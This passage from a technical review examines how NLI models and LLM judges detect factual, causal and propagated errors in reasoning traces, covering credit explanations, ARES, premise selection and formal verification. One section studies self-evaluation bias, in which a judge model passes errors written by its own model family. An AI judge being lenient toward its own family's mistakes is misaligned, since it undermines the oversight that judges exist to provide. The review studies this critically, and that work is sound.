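Fine-tuning can help without such an overlap. The model card for *attest grounding large*, an encoder tuned to check answers against source documents, reports a test on 500 examples from the RAGTruth dataset, with no source document appearing in both training and test. Fine-tuning raised F1 from 0.64 to 0.75, close to the 0.76 that Claude Opus 4.8 reached as a judge. Precision rose from 0.49 to 0.73, while recall fell from 0.92 to 0.78. The F1 gain is much smaller than DeBERTa's on the credit data, where F1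 rose from 0.28 to 0.82. The two gains are only loosely comparable, because nearly 40 percent of the RAGTruth examples contain an error, which makes the untuned score much higher.

Splitting by applicant would not be enough in the causal check, because the judge sees only the point and the verdict and could memorise the sentence itself. The original German credit dataset has only 20 features, and Yuan and colleagues reduced each numerical one they kept to two values, such as high and low. Different applicants therefore share many of the same facts, and three models describing those facts will often write nearly the same sentence. A harder test would hold out whole features, training the judge on points about savings and employment and testing it on points about housing and earlier loans.

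### Matching good and bad words

Before tuning, every encoder had a lower AUROC on causal errors than on factual ones. After tuning, AUROC was higher on causal errors for every model except RoBERTa and DeBERTa, whose two scores were practically equal, and F1 was higher on causal errors for all nine models. Models that had been near or below chance at detecting causal errors learned to do it almost perfectly from about 219 examples of errors.

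The narrow definition of a causal error probably explains this. It covers only reversed reasons, so a judge can find nearly all of them by deciding whether the point sounds good or bad and then checking whether the verdict matches.

| How the point sounds | "Good credit" | "Bad credit" |
|---|---|---|
| Good | Pass | Flag |
| Bad | Flag | Pass |

Judging whether a sentence sounds good or bad is one of the oldest and easiest tasks in language processing. It requires no knowledge of lending and no inference from one statement to another. Relying on it here is fair in a sense, because it is the task the annotators defined, and a bank would want to catch reversed reasons by any means. But an F1 of 0.92 on this task is little evidence that the judge would notice a reason that is irrelevant or far too weak.

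A judge that relies on tone will also fail when a sentence's tone doesn't match its meaning. "She has never missed a payment and has no debts" is full of negative words but describes an excellent applicant, while "She has successfully obtained six loans this year" sounds positive but should worry a lender. Testing the tuned models on a few hundred sentences like these would show whether they learned to rely on tone.

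A simpler experiment would use a list of good and bad words as a baseline, counting which kind dominates in each point and comparing the result with the verdict. Wu and colleagues write that they did not examine keyword-based methods and leave open whether NLI is meaningfully better. This is a serious gap for the causal check. If a word list scored an F1 of 0.85, a neural judge would add only a few points, and if it scored 0.40, the worry about tone would mostly disappear.

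The factual check needs a different control, in which the same encoder is tuned on the reasoning points without the profiles. It could then succeed only by learning which claims tend to be false in this dataset. A high score would mean that the full judge may not be comparing the reasoning points with the profiles either.

### Why a difference in p-values does not measure improvement

The F1 scores show how much fine-tuning changed detection, but Wu and colleagues base their formal argument on p-values. They ran the rank-sum test before and after tuning, subtracted the second p-value from the first, and plotted the differences. They state on their conference poster that a positive difference means better detection after tuning.

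A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the judge's scores had no relation to the errors. It depends on how well the judge separates the groups, but also on how many points there are, and it has no fixed relation to accuracy. Once a judge is clearly better than chance, its p-value is practically zero and has nowhere left to fall. The results for four judges show what this does to the differences:

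| Judge and check | p before | p after | Drop in p | AUROC before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, causal | 0.75 | below 0.01 | about 0.75 | 0.49 to 0.97 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE, causal | 0.05 | below 0.01 | about 0.05 | 0.53 to 0.98 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual | 0.07 | below 0.01 | about 0.07 | 0.55 to 0.77 |
| RoBERTa-large, causal | below 0.01 | below 0.01 | below 0.01 | 0.67 to 0.99 |

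Llama-3.2-3B and Phi-3.5-MoE improved by almost the same amount, but the p-value fell about fifteen times as much for Llama-3.2-3B. Phi-3.5-MoE improved about twice as much as Llama-3.1-8B, yet its p-value fell less. RoBERTa improved from mediocre to nearly perfect, while its p-value barely changed.

The comparison should report the change in AUROC or F1 with a confidence interval, calculated by resampling whole applicants so that each applicant's 19 points stay together. The changes from fine-tuning are so large that they would almost certainly pass this test. Resampling this way matters more in the test for self-evaluation bias, where p-values are the main evidence.

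### Do the models pass their own errors?

Self-evaluation bias is a model's tendency to accept errors made by itself or by models of its own family. It would be a serious problem for a bank that used one model both to generate reasoning and to judge it, because the judge would be most likely to miss the errors it was meant to catch.

Among the points that contain errors, Wu and colleagues used the rank-sum test to check whether each judge gave higher entailment scores to those written by its own model family than to those written by other families. Gemma-2-2B and Phi-3.5-mini judged their own writing, while Gemma-2-9B and Phi-3.5-MoE judged that of a smaller relative. Wu and colleagues left out the Llama judges because these could hardly detect errors before tuning. This excluded the family that had written 46 percent of the points.

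They again report the results as differences, this time the p-value after tuning minus the p-value before it. They count a higher p-value after tuning as less bias, and conclude that fine-tuning "effectively mitigates" the bias. The differences don't show how large the bias was. A judge might pass 60 percent of its own family's errors and 30 percent of other families', or 60 and 55 percent, and with enough data points either gap would give a low p-value.

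With a small sample, by contrast, the test can easily miss a moderate bias. If each family wrote a third of the 72 factual errors, the test would compare 24 errors with 48. A randomly chosen error from the judge's own family would have to outscore one from another family about 62 percent of the time for the difference to be significant. A high p-value after tuning is therefore weak evidence that the bias has gone.

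Even a clear difference in scores would have two possible explanations. Gemma may be more likely to accept errors because Gemma made them, or Gemma's errors may be subtler and harder for any judge to detect. One could test this by giving the same errors to a judge from outside the three families, such as RoBERTa. If RoBERTa also accepted Gemma's errors more often, the cause would be that the errors are harder to detect.

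The causal check is also hard to interpret because the untuned Gemma models and Phi-3.5-mini scored erroneous points above sound ones in general, so it is hard to say what a bias toward their own errors means.

Fine-tuning probably reduces the practical harm of a judge's leniency toward its own model family, simply because a judge that catches over 90 percent of causal errors misses few from any model. It would be useful to report the share of errors each judge missed before and after tuning, with separate figures for its own family and for the others.

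### Training with fewer labels

Tuning works well but requires people to label the points, and two authors had to read all 1,872. Largely the same team tries to reduce that work in *Semi-Supervised Learning to Improve Detection of Factual and Causal Errors* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026). They keep the same two comparisons for each point but train the judge on a small labelled set and many unlabelled explanations, which a language model can produce in any quantity. The paper appeared in the proceedings of GroundLM, a 2026 workshop on tying model output to sources.

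Pseudo-labelling, the simpler of the two methods, tunes the judge on the labelled points, has it label the unlabelled ones, and then trains it on the labels it is confident about as if a person had supplied them. The judge can learn its own mistakes this way. A strict confidence threshold reduces that risk but discards much of the data, and when reasoning errors are rare, it may discard most of the examples that contain them.

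Their other method, FreeMatch, adjusts the threshold during training to follow the judge's average confidence on the unlabelled data. It also lowers the threshold for any class to which the judge assigns little probability overall. Suppose the average confidence is 0.90, and the judge gives "error" an average probability of 0.05 and "no error" 0.95. The threshold is then 0.90 for "no error" and 0.90 × 0.05/0.95, or about 0.05, for "error".

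With only two classes, the judge's chosen class always has a probability of at least 0.5, so every point it labels an error would enter the training data as one. This keeps the rare class from disappearing but also adds false alarms. Almost four fifths of the factual errors that the untuned DeBERTa flagged were false alarms. Starting from a judge already trained on some human labels should help.

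Liu and colleagues tested encoders and generative models as judges, with different amounts of labelled data. Semi-supervised training consistently beat the untuned judges and fine-tuning on the labelled points alone, and FreeMatch was generally more robust than plain pseudo-labelling. Both methods still need human labels for testing. At the error rate in the credit data, a bank would have to label about 2,600 points to collect 100 factual errors.

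## How is entailment checked along a chain of many steps?

The reasoning points in the credit data stand side by side, so a judge can score each one without reading the others. The steps of a calculation or proof build on each other, and a checker has to decide which earlier text to take as given. Take the flawed solution to the loan problem, in which a woman borrows 4,800 euros for two years at a fixed charge of 10 percent:

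1. The charge is 480 euros.
2. She has to repay 4,800 + 480 = 5,280 euros.
3. She makes 12 monthly payments.
4. Each instalment is 5,280 / 12 = 440 euros.

Step 3 should say 24. Step 4 is a propagated error, meaning it follows from the earlier steps but is wrong because one of them is wrong.

### Three simple choices of premise

| Premise | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| The problem alone | It doesn't state the 480 euros that step 2 adds, so the checker may flag step 2, which is right |
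| The previous step alone | Step 4 needs the total from step 2, but step 3 gives only the number of payments |
| Everything so far | Steps 2 and 3 together entail step 4, so the checker passes 440 euros |

The problem entails that she repays 5,280 euros, but a checker that sees only the problem must calculate the charge itself to confirm this. To check the last step of a long proof, it would have to redo the whole proof. A checker that sees only the previous step would reject even a corrected step 3, because step 2 doesn't mention the length of the loan.

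Whether passing step 4 is a mistake depends on what the checker is for. Flagging step 3 is enough to show where the reasoning went wrong, which is all that ProcessBench tests, but a reader who takes the instalment from the last line needs a warning there too.

Two metrics from 2023, ROSCOE and ReCEval, compare texts mostly in pairs. ROSCOE uses NLI to check whether a step contradicts any sentence of the source or any earlier step. ReCEval splits a step into premises and a conclusion, then scores whether the premises entail the conclusion and whether the conclusion contradicts earlier text. According to Lee and Hockenmaier, ReCEval combines the entailment model with a measure of the information a piece of text adds, based on how much the text raises the probability a model gives to the answer. Text that raises this probability from 0.25 to 0.50 adds one bit.

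A contradiction check could catch step 3, since 12 monthly payments don't fit a two-year loan. But it would pass a fee that the problem never mentions. And when a step needs three or more premises, no pair of earlier statements contains them all.

### Selecting the premises

Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025), in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math reasoning with LLMs*, have a language model pick out the earlier steps that each step relies on. They define the premises as the smallest set of earlier steps that is enough to verify the new one. For step 4, these are steps 2 and 3. The check then has three parts:

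1. The model lists the premises of every step, with the question itself available as a premise.
2. It checks each step's arithmetic in isolation and its logic against the listed premises only.
3. A program follows the links between steps. If a step passed its own check but rests on a wrong premise, the program marks it as a propagated error (the paper's term is "accumulation error").

Step 4 would pass its own check, then receive the propagated label because of step 3. This gives a usable label to the kind of step whose correctness REVEAL (Jacovi et al.) left undefined.

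The table shows how often two models labelled steps correctly in wrong solutions to school mathematics problems.

| Model and premise | Correct steps | Steps with their own error | Propagated errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, everything so far | 96.8% | 60.9% | 12.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, selected premises | 88.8% | 75.3% | 57.5% |
| GPT-4o, everything so far | 95.8% | 48.2% | 13.2% |
| GPT-4o, selected premises | 94.2% | 55.1% | 44.9% |

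The improvement on propagated errors is large, but part of it may come from asking the model simpler questions. When the model saw everything up to the current step, it had to choose among four labels in a single answer. When it saw only selected premises, it answered separate questions about arithmetic and logic, and the program assigned the fourth label. The reference labels came from another model, o1-preview, and when two authors checked 71 samples by hand, they found problems with the error labels in 5.

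Selecting premises works only if the model finds nearly all of them. An extra premise does little harm, but a missing one makes a sound step look unsupported. GPT-4o found 94 percent of the premises in the school problems. The much smaller Llama-3.1-8B found 82 percent in competition problems. Its accuracy on fully correct solutions to those problems was 91 percent when it checked each step against everything before it, but 51 percent when it used only the selected premises. Larger models have made selection more practical, and the diagnosis tool in *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) uses GPT-5 to select premises.

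### Weighting each step by its chance of being sound

Once a model has selected the premises, it still has to treat each one as right or wrong. You, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains*, instead let a doubtful step count in proportion to its chance of being sound. They call their method ARES, short for Autoregressive Reasoning Entailment Stability. (An unrelated tool for evaluating retrieval has the same name.)

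ARES divides a trace into base claims, which the problem supplies, and derived claims, which are the steps. Its entailment model takes a set of claims and a hypothesis and returns a probability. In the main experiments, this is a language model that picks one of seven labels, from "Very Likely" (1.0) through "Neutral" (0.5) to "Very Unlikely" (0). Neutral has its own value here, unlike in the entailment score used on the credit data.

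One run of the algorithm goes as follows:

1. Start with an empty premise set and add each base claim with a fixed probability, such as 0.95.
2. Score the first step against the premise set.
3. Add that step to the set with a probability equal to its score. If the score is 0.90, the step goes in nine times out of ten.
4. Score the next step against the new set, add it or leave it out in the same way, and continue to the end of the trace.

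A step's final score is its average score over many runs. ARES flags the step if the final score falls below a threshold that You and colleagues choose using labelled examples.

The average estimates an exact quantity. Let α stand for one selection of the earlier claims, C(α) for the claims in that selection, and E for the entailment model. With n base claims, the score of step k is

τₖ = Σ Pr(α) · E(C(α), step k)

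where the sum runs over every possible selection. The probability Pr(α) is a product with one factor per claim. A base claim contributes its fixed probability if it is in the selection, and one minus that probability if it is not. A step contributes its entailment probability given the selected claims before it, or one minus that. The sum has 2ⁿ⁺ᵏ⁻¹ terms. Even if the base claims are always included, the last step of a 50-step trace has about 560 trillion possible selections of earlier steps, which is why ARES samples them.

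Here is the loan calculation with invented entailment probabilities. The problem is always in the premise set.

| Step | Earlier steps in the premise set | Share of runs | Entailment probability | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Charge of 480 | None | 100% | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 2. Total of 5,280 | Step 1 | 90% | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| | Not step 1 | 10% | 0.50 | |
| 3. Twelve payments | Any | 100% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
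| 4. Instalment of 440 | Steps 2 and 3 | 8.6% | 0.90 | 0.13 |
| | Step 3 but not step 2 | 1.4% | 0.50 | |
| | Not step 3 | 90% | 0.05 | |

Step 2 scores 0.90 × 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.86. Step 4 scores 0.086 × 0.90 + 0.014 × 0.50 + 0.90 × 0.05, or about 0.13. ARES flags step 4 because "12 monthly payments" is missing from the premise set in nine runs out of ten. If the premise set always included everything before step 4, the step would score 0.90 and pass.

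Sound steps also score lower as a trace gets longer. Suppose each step needs the one before it, and the entailment model returns 0.95 when that step is present and 0 when it is missing. Step k then scores 0.95ᵏ, which drops below 0.5 at step 14 and reaches 0.08 at step 50, even though every step is sound. In an example from You and colleagues, ARES gave two sound steps 0.79 and 0.82, while checking each against everything before it gave both 1.00. A threshold tuned on similar traces can allow for this drop, but a fixed threshold of 0.5, like the one for the credit data, could not.

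### Three requirements and one guarantee

You and colleagues want a checker to meet three requirements:

- **Robust**: earlier errors do not distort the judgment of the current step.
- **Causal**: later steps do not affect that judgment. This is about the order of the steps and has nothing to do with causal errors.
- **Sufficient**: the premise includes every relevant claim.

Checking a step against the source alone is robust but not sufficient, and adding all the earlier steps makes the check sufficient but no longer robust. A language model that judges the whole trace at once is also given the later steps, so its judgment is neither robust nor causal. You et al. credit only ARES with all three properties. Its sufficiency is only approximate, because a single run can leave out a sound step that a later step needs. In the loan example, 14 percent of runs leave out step 2.

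The statistical guarantee concerns the number of runs. For a trace with m steps, the required number is

N ≥ ln(2m/δ) / (2ε²)

With at least that many runs, the probability that every estimated score lies within ε of its exact value is at least 1 − δ. For each step, the proof uses Hoeffding's inequality to bound the probability that an average of independent samples differs from its expected value by more than ε. It then adds up these bounds across the steps. With ε and δ both at 0.1, the four-step loan solution needs 220 runs and a ten-step trace needs 265.

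The exact value in this guarantee is the τ that the same entailment model would produce if one could sum over every selection. If the model wrongly gave "12 monthly payments" a probability of 0.95, ARES would estimate that wrong score precisely and then pass step 4 as well. The theorem doesn't cover errors by the entailment model or the choice of threshold, so the abstract's phrase "certified statistical guarantees of its soundness" overstates the result.

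### Results on benchmarks and long synthetic chains

You et al. tested ARES on PRMBench, DeltaBench and two datasets they built. In ClaimTrees, the problem lists rules such as "if I have AZ, I can derive DG", and the trace applies one rule after another. One of the rules it uses is missing from the list, so every step from there on is unsound. CaptainCookRecipes similarly removes an ingredient that later cooking steps depend on.

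The table gives macro-F1 with GPT-4o-mini as the entailment model. The DeltaBench column is not comparable with the F1 scores that He and colleagues report, because those scores cover only the faulty sections.

| Method | PRMBench | DeltaBench | ClaimTrees | Recipes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARES | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.63 |
| Everything so far | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.43 |
| Source alone | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
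| Best ROSCOE or ReCEval score | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Whole trace judged at once | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.53 |

Across the four datasets, ARES's average lead over the best alternative on each is about eight points, and ClaimTrees contributes about seven of those points. On the two existing benchmarks, ARES is roughly level with the best alternative. You et al. explain that naturally occurring traces contain few propagated errors and that annotators don't always mark them. With the smaller Qwen3-4B as the entailment model, ARES led only on ClaimTrees, and a ROSCOE score beat it on the recipes by 0.60 to 0.52. ARES needs a model that already judges single entailments well.

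On long ClaimTrees traces, of up to 50 steps, ARES kept a macro-F1 of at least 0.89, while the other methods fell to between 0.30 and 0.40. But the comparison lacks an obvious baseline. Because everything after the missing rule is unsound, a checker could test each step against everything so far, find the first failure, and flag all the steps after it. In the printed example, the ordinary check flagged the step with the missing rule but passed the next one, so this baseline would have classified both correctly.

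The recipes are a better test because steps that don't depend on an earlier error can still be sound. For example, cutting a tomato is still sound when the cilantro is missing. On the recipes, the lead over using the source alone is four points. When You et al. planted errors in ClaimTrees that no later step relied on, checking each step against everything before it scored at least 0.98, about the same as ARES.

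ARES also needs many more model calls. It reuses stored results when the same premise set comes up again, which reduces the number of calls to between 3 and 31 percent of the theoretical figure. DeltaBench is at the high end of that range, and an average trace of 16 sections needs roughly 1,400 calls, compared with 16 if each section is checked once. Loosening ε from 0.1 to 0.4 cuts the number of runs about fifteenfold and lowers the DeltaBench score from 0.71 to 0.69, slightly below the score of the single check. The extra calls are hard to justify unless propagated errors are common.

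### Translating steps into formal logic

A logic solver can replace the entailment model if the steps are first translated into formulas. *VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model for the translation and the Z3 solver for the check. In its worked example, Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob, and under the rules in a document, anyone under 21 who lives with a parent qualifies for benefits. One step in the trace is that Charlie is at most 18 in 2023. Nothing so far entails this, so the language model adds a commonsense premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus the birth year. Z3 can then derive the step. It could not have derived that Charlie was 15 or under, since someone born in 2005 may be 18 in 2023.

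Few traces pass the check. On tax law questions, 80 percent of the answers were right but only 15 percent of the traces passed, so a failed check is weak evidence of an error. A pass is more informative, because 87 percent of the traces that passed had the right answer. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the solver cannot guarantee that the translation or the added premises are correct.

The benefits example works because the document states a rule. A loan profile contains no rule that missed repayments make someone a bad risk, so the model would have to supply one as common sense. The solver would then accept the most debatable part of the decision without checking it.

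Several 2026 systems try to limit errors in translation. *VeryTrace* (Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues, 2026) has one model extract the facts and constraints before it sees the trace, so that it can't drop a constraint to match a trace that violates it. *LogicTrack* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) checks each step as the model writes it. The solver may use the source, conclusions that have already passed, and background knowledge that the step relies on, such as "a father is a parent", as long as that knowledge is written out. *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References* (2026) first tests a step against the premises its human author cited. If the step fails, the paper repeats the test with all the original premises, and a person then decides whether the reasoning, the translation or the dataset's annotation is at fault.

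*FaithSieve* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies the approach to mathematical proofs. Its system splits a proof into about 16 small transitions on average and selects about five suspicious ones. A language model turns these into precise claims. Simple numerical claims go to a calculator, and most others go to Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step is formally valid. Before Lean's result can count, a language model compares the formal statement with the original and rejects it if the meaning has changed. If Lean finds no proof within ten minutes, the system treats the result as inconclusive rather than as an error.

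Without small units, a prover can skip over a mistake. If step 1 of the loan solution gave the charge as 500 euros but step 2 still gave the total as 5,280, Lean could prove the total directly from the problem without using step 1.

Wang and colleagues tested the system on proofs by GPT-4o, in which doctoral students had marked the first error. The system, running on GPT-5.4, correctly identified the first wrong step, or the absence of one, in 81.4 percent of 350 olympiad proofs, compared with 72.3 percent when GPT-5.4 judged the proofs directly. On 200 university-level proofs, the figures were 84.5 and 75.0 percent.

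Formal checking mainly reduced false alarms on olympiad proofs, from 33 to 14 of the 153 correct ones. Formal checking and direct judging each flagged 189 of the 197 flawed proofs, but formal checking located the error correctly in 13 more of them. The score fell to 73.4 percent without Lean and the calculator, and to 70.9 percent without the strict comparison of meanings, which is lower than for direct judging.

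That comparison is unreliable. Two experts reviewed 135 translations and found 20 that had changed the meaning, 13 of which the language model had accepted. A ten-point benefit is hard to reconcile with a filter that misses so many errors.

FaithSieve used about 125,000 tokens per problem, 137 times as many as direct judging. The direct judge was a weak baseline because it had to reply with only a step number or "correct", in at most 64 tokens. Wang and colleagues tested whether more computation alone would close the gap, using Qwen3.5-9B on 200 traces from BIG-Bench Mistake. FaithSieve scored 61.0 percent. A majority vote over 241 direct judgments, using about as many tokens, scored 51.0 percent, and the best system that only discussed the trace in ordinary language scored 55.5 percent.

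## When does an NLI judge give the wrong verdict?

Methods that score either separate reasoning points or a long chain rely on a model that labels one pair of texts at a time, and some of that model's mistakes are predictable.

De Santis, Bonetti and colleagues (2026) collected such mistakes in a side experiment in *Comparing Human and Large Language Model Interpretation of Implicit Information*. They took 30 sentences about everyday situations from two question sets, COPA and SocialIQA, and had two language models list what each sentence states or implies. People then labelled each item as stated, deducible or wrong. The researchers used a template to turn the items into short hypotheses, which a DeBERTa encoder trained on MultiNLI compared with the original sentences. The table shows how often the encoder's top label was entailment.

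| Sentences and model that listed the items | Stated | Deducible | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| COPA, GPT-4o mini | 97% | 72% | 64% |
| COPA, Mistral Large 2 | 97% | 39% | 18% |
| SocialIQA, GPT-4o mini | 95% | 58% | 86% |
| SocialIQA, Mistral Large 2 | 85% | 17% | 0% |

The encoder recognised most stated items, but its results on wrong ones ranged from 0 to 86 percent. The individual examples are more informative than these rates because the paper doesn't give the number of items in each group. The last column may be based on very few cases, since 6 out of 7 would give 86 percent.

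### Shared words

In that experiment, the template produced the hypothesis "Bar is at" from an item with a missing part. The hypothesis makes no claim, but the encoder gave it a high probability of entailment, apparently because its words matched the premise.

Meaningful sentences can cause the same mistake. De Paiva, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Math Natural Language Inference*, used this pair, shortened here:

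- Premise: "Magnetic monopoles form an abelian group."
- Hypothesis: "Monopoles form an abelian group."

The annotators chose neutral because the premise covers only the magnetic kind. The first five language models tested all chose entailment. Every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise, but dropping "magnetic" makes the claim broader. A loan trace could broaden a claim in the same way by changing "she has no credit card debt" to "she has no debt".

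### Reported and expected events

The COPA sentence "The sales associate accused the girl of stealing" leaves open whether she was guilty. De Santis and colleagues' encoder judged that she was, and the language model that had listed the item also treated the theft as fact, so switching to a generative model doesn't necessarily fix the problem. The encoder made a similar mistake with a man who "anticipated cold weather on his trip". It gave a high entailment score to the claim that he experienced cold weather.

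The encoder also made the opposite mistake. "Even though she had homework to do that night, Jesse helped Skylar study" entails that Jesse had homework, but the encoder gave this inference a high contradiction score, as if the second half of the sentence cancelled the first.

The German credit profiles hardly test this, because they only list an applicant's features. A bank's files may also contain letters and notes, such as "she expects a promotion in March" or "her former landlord claims she owes rent". A judge that treats the expected promotion as a fact would approve a reasoning point about her higher salary.

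### Numbers and mathematics

An NLI judge can reject a correct claim when the claim and the document use different units. In an example from *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), the document gives the boiling point of water as 212F and the claim gives it as 100C. A specialised checker with 7 billion parameters rejected the claim. A model with 1 billion parameters that wrote out its reasoning accepted it, but its trace contained a factual error, equating 100C with 100F before doing the conversion correctly.

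The people who build the tests can also make mistakes with numbers. *FinNLI* (Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a company's management fees were $606,000 in 2013 and $535,000 in 2014. The paper labels the hypothesis that the fees were lower in 2014 a contradiction, although it is true. This pair was one of the examples in the prompt used to generate hypotheses. Finance experts labelled the test set separately, but the training labels came directly from the generating model.

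De Paiva and colleagues tested models on the language of mathematics rather than on calculation. Three of them wrote hypotheses for 31 sentences from category theory abstracts, which gave 279 pairs divided equally among entailment, contradiction and neutral. Ten language models scored between 71 and 91 percent. Most had the most trouble with neutral pairs, and Llama 3 got only 48 percent of those right. For example, some models judged that "In the nilpotent case, this nerve is known to be a Kan complex" contradicts the statement that the nerve is not known to be one. They ignored the fact that the first sentence covers only the nilpotent case, while the second is about nerves in general.

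The models were also inconsistent. If A contradicts B, then B contradicts A, but swapping the two sentences changed about a tenth of the models' contradiction verdicts. All ten models date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence about current models.

### Long premises

A long premise offers more chances for a misleading match, and a short hypothesis may depend on only one sentence of it. SummaC, the method of Laban and colleagues, therefore compares the texts sentence by sentence. These are the entailment probabilities for the summary described earlier, which scored 0.91 as a whole:

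| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Document sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Document sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Document sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| **Highest** | **0.98** | **0.99** | **0.04** |

The simpler version of SummaC averages the bottom row, which gives 0.67. With a cut-off of 0.5, the summary would pass despite its unsupported third sentence. A checker of reasoning points should therefore keep the separate scores.

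Taking the highest value also makes the method sensitive to chance errors. Suppose an encoder wrongly gives a high score to 2 percent of unrelated sentence pairs. If these errors are independent, a false claim checked against a document of 33 sentences has a 49 percent chance of getting at least one wrong high score. The refined version reduces this risk by using all the scores in a column. It counts how many fall into each of 50 ranges and applies learned weights to the counts. This raised balanced accuracy from 72.1 to 74.4 percent.

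Splitting the premise into sentences fails when the support for a hypothesis is spread over several of them. An encoder trained only on MultiNLI reached 70.3 percent balanced accuracy when it compared each document sentence with single summary sentences, but 58.7 percent when it compared each one with the whole summary. Laban and colleagues conclude that the premise should be split no finer than the hypothesis. The claim "She has a steady job but almost no savings" might need support from two sentences of the profile, so the claim should be split too.

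A sentence can also be unclear without its context. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) gives an example in which the premise is "However, it was not implemented until 1998" and the hypothesis is that the programming language Plankalkül was not implemented until 1998. The encoder labeled the pair neutral because only the previous sentence explained what "it" was. With the full context added, the input often exceeded the encoder's limit of 512 tokens.

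One remedy is to rewrite each sentence so that it makes sense alone, but an NLI model is a poor judge of whether the rewriting worked. *From Articles to Premises* (2026) points out that a sentence copied unchanged can get a high entailment score, and therefore subtracts a penalty for words shared with the original. For long documents, another option is to retrieve the few passages most relevant to each claim, which *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (2025) describes as more scalable.

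### Unfamiliar domains

Some inferences depend on knowing the field. In an example from Magomere and colleagues, the premise describes a company with stable cash flow, a shrinking market share and rising costs. The hypothesis is that the company probably faces growing financial pressure. A general reader might choose neutral because the premise never mentions pressure, but the intended label is entailment.

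FinNLI has 21,304 pairs, with premises from annual reports, regulatory filings and calls with investors. GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B wrote the hypotheses, and three finance experts labelled each of the 3,304 test pairs. The table shows each model's macro F1 on the test pairs.

| Model | Preparation | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3 | General NLI data | 69.54 |
| BART-large | General NLI data | 72.09 |
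| BART-large | General NLI data, then FinNLI | 74.18 |
| RoBERTa-large | FinNLI | 74.57 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | Prompt only | 74.74 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Prompt only | 78.62 |

BART-large and DeBERTa-v3, which belong to the same model families as two of the encoders in the credit study, were about 90 percent accurate on MultiNLI but 71 and 68 percent accurate on FinNLI. Magomere and colleagues attribute the drop to the change from general to financial text. But they also chose many test pairs because another general-purpose NLI model had disagreed with the intended label, which made the test harder for reasons unrelated to finance.

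Other results suggest that a lack of financial knowledge is only part of the difficulty. Extra pretraining on financial documents raised a smaller encoder's score by just 0.3 points. The researchers examined 60 of Llama's errors and attributed 16 percent to a lack of financial knowledge and 26 percent to assumptions that the premise didn't support. Llama labelled 404 of the 995 neutral pairs as entailment. For example, a promise to be "economically prudent" does not guarantee that a company will put cost-effective decisions first.

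The judge's score depended heavily on which model wrote the hypotheses. BART-large, trained only on general data, scored 80.4 on hypotheses written by Llama and 65.2 on those written by GPT-4. A bank that switches to a different model for its credit explanations should therefore test its judge again, even if the loans are similar. All the models in this comparison date from 2024 or earlier.

### Guessing from the hypothesis alone

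A judge may get the right label without using the premise. Someone writing examples for a dataset can add "no" to make a contradiction or "may" to make a neutral sentence. A model trained on the data can learn these accidental clues, called dataset artefacts, instead of learning to compare the texts. It would then tend to label "She may have other income" as neutral, whatever information the profile gave about her income.

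In the hypotheses that Llama wrote for FinNLI, the strongest clue to the label was the word "may", which pointed to neutral. Magomere and colleagues removed the pairs that contributed most to such patterns, which cut the strength of the clue from "might" by more than half. Afterward, the strongest clue was a large overlap in words between premise and hypothesis, which pointed to entailment. Training data can therefore teach a judge to rely on word overlap, the shortcut that makes it accept "monopoles" for "magnetic monopoles".

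De Paiva and colleagues checked for guessing by replacing every premise with the unrelated sentence "Right adjoints preserve limits", which made neutral the correct label for every pair. The four models in their results table chose neutral for 96 to 100 percent of the pairs, which is good evidence that they used the premise. The hypotheses may still contain clues to the original labels that these models had no chance to learn, because the models had not been trained on the dataset. To test for such clues, one would have to train a classifier on the hypotheses alone and see whether it beat chance.

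### How much of claim checking is matching?

A benchmark without artefacts may still require little more than finding the right sentence. Rao and Callison-Burch studied LLM-AggreFact, a collection of nine datasets for checking claims against documents. They had GPT-4o-mini explain its verdict on 30,400 examples and kept the 24,100 explanations whose verdict matched the label. They reviewed 1,000 of these by hand and identified six kinds of reasoning.

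Direct matching, in which the model finds a passage that states or contradicts the claim, was by far the most common method. Combining information from several places was much rarer overall, although it was needed in about half the cases in one dataset of news summaries. Step-by-step checking accounted for at most about 0.9 percent of cases in any dataset.

These results probably understate the benchmark's difficulty, because the researchers discarded the examples that GPT-4o-mini got wrong. Finding a passage that paraphrases a claim can also require understanding. Still, a high score on these datasets is mainly evidence that a judge can do something like the factual check on a loan trace. It is weak evidence that the judge can do the causal check, where the verdict doesn't appear in the premise in any form.

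The mistakes also differ by field. Rao and Callison-Burch trained a checker with 1 billion parameters on the explanations and sorted its errors by type. On general claims, the most common error was accepting a claim because it shared words with the source. On scientific claims, the most common error, at 41 percent, was rejecting a claim because the source didn't state every detail. On mathematical claims, 43 percent of errors were failed calculations. A larger checker might make a different mix of errors, but a bank shouldn't assume that a remedy for one field will help in another.

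### Sending uncertain cases to people

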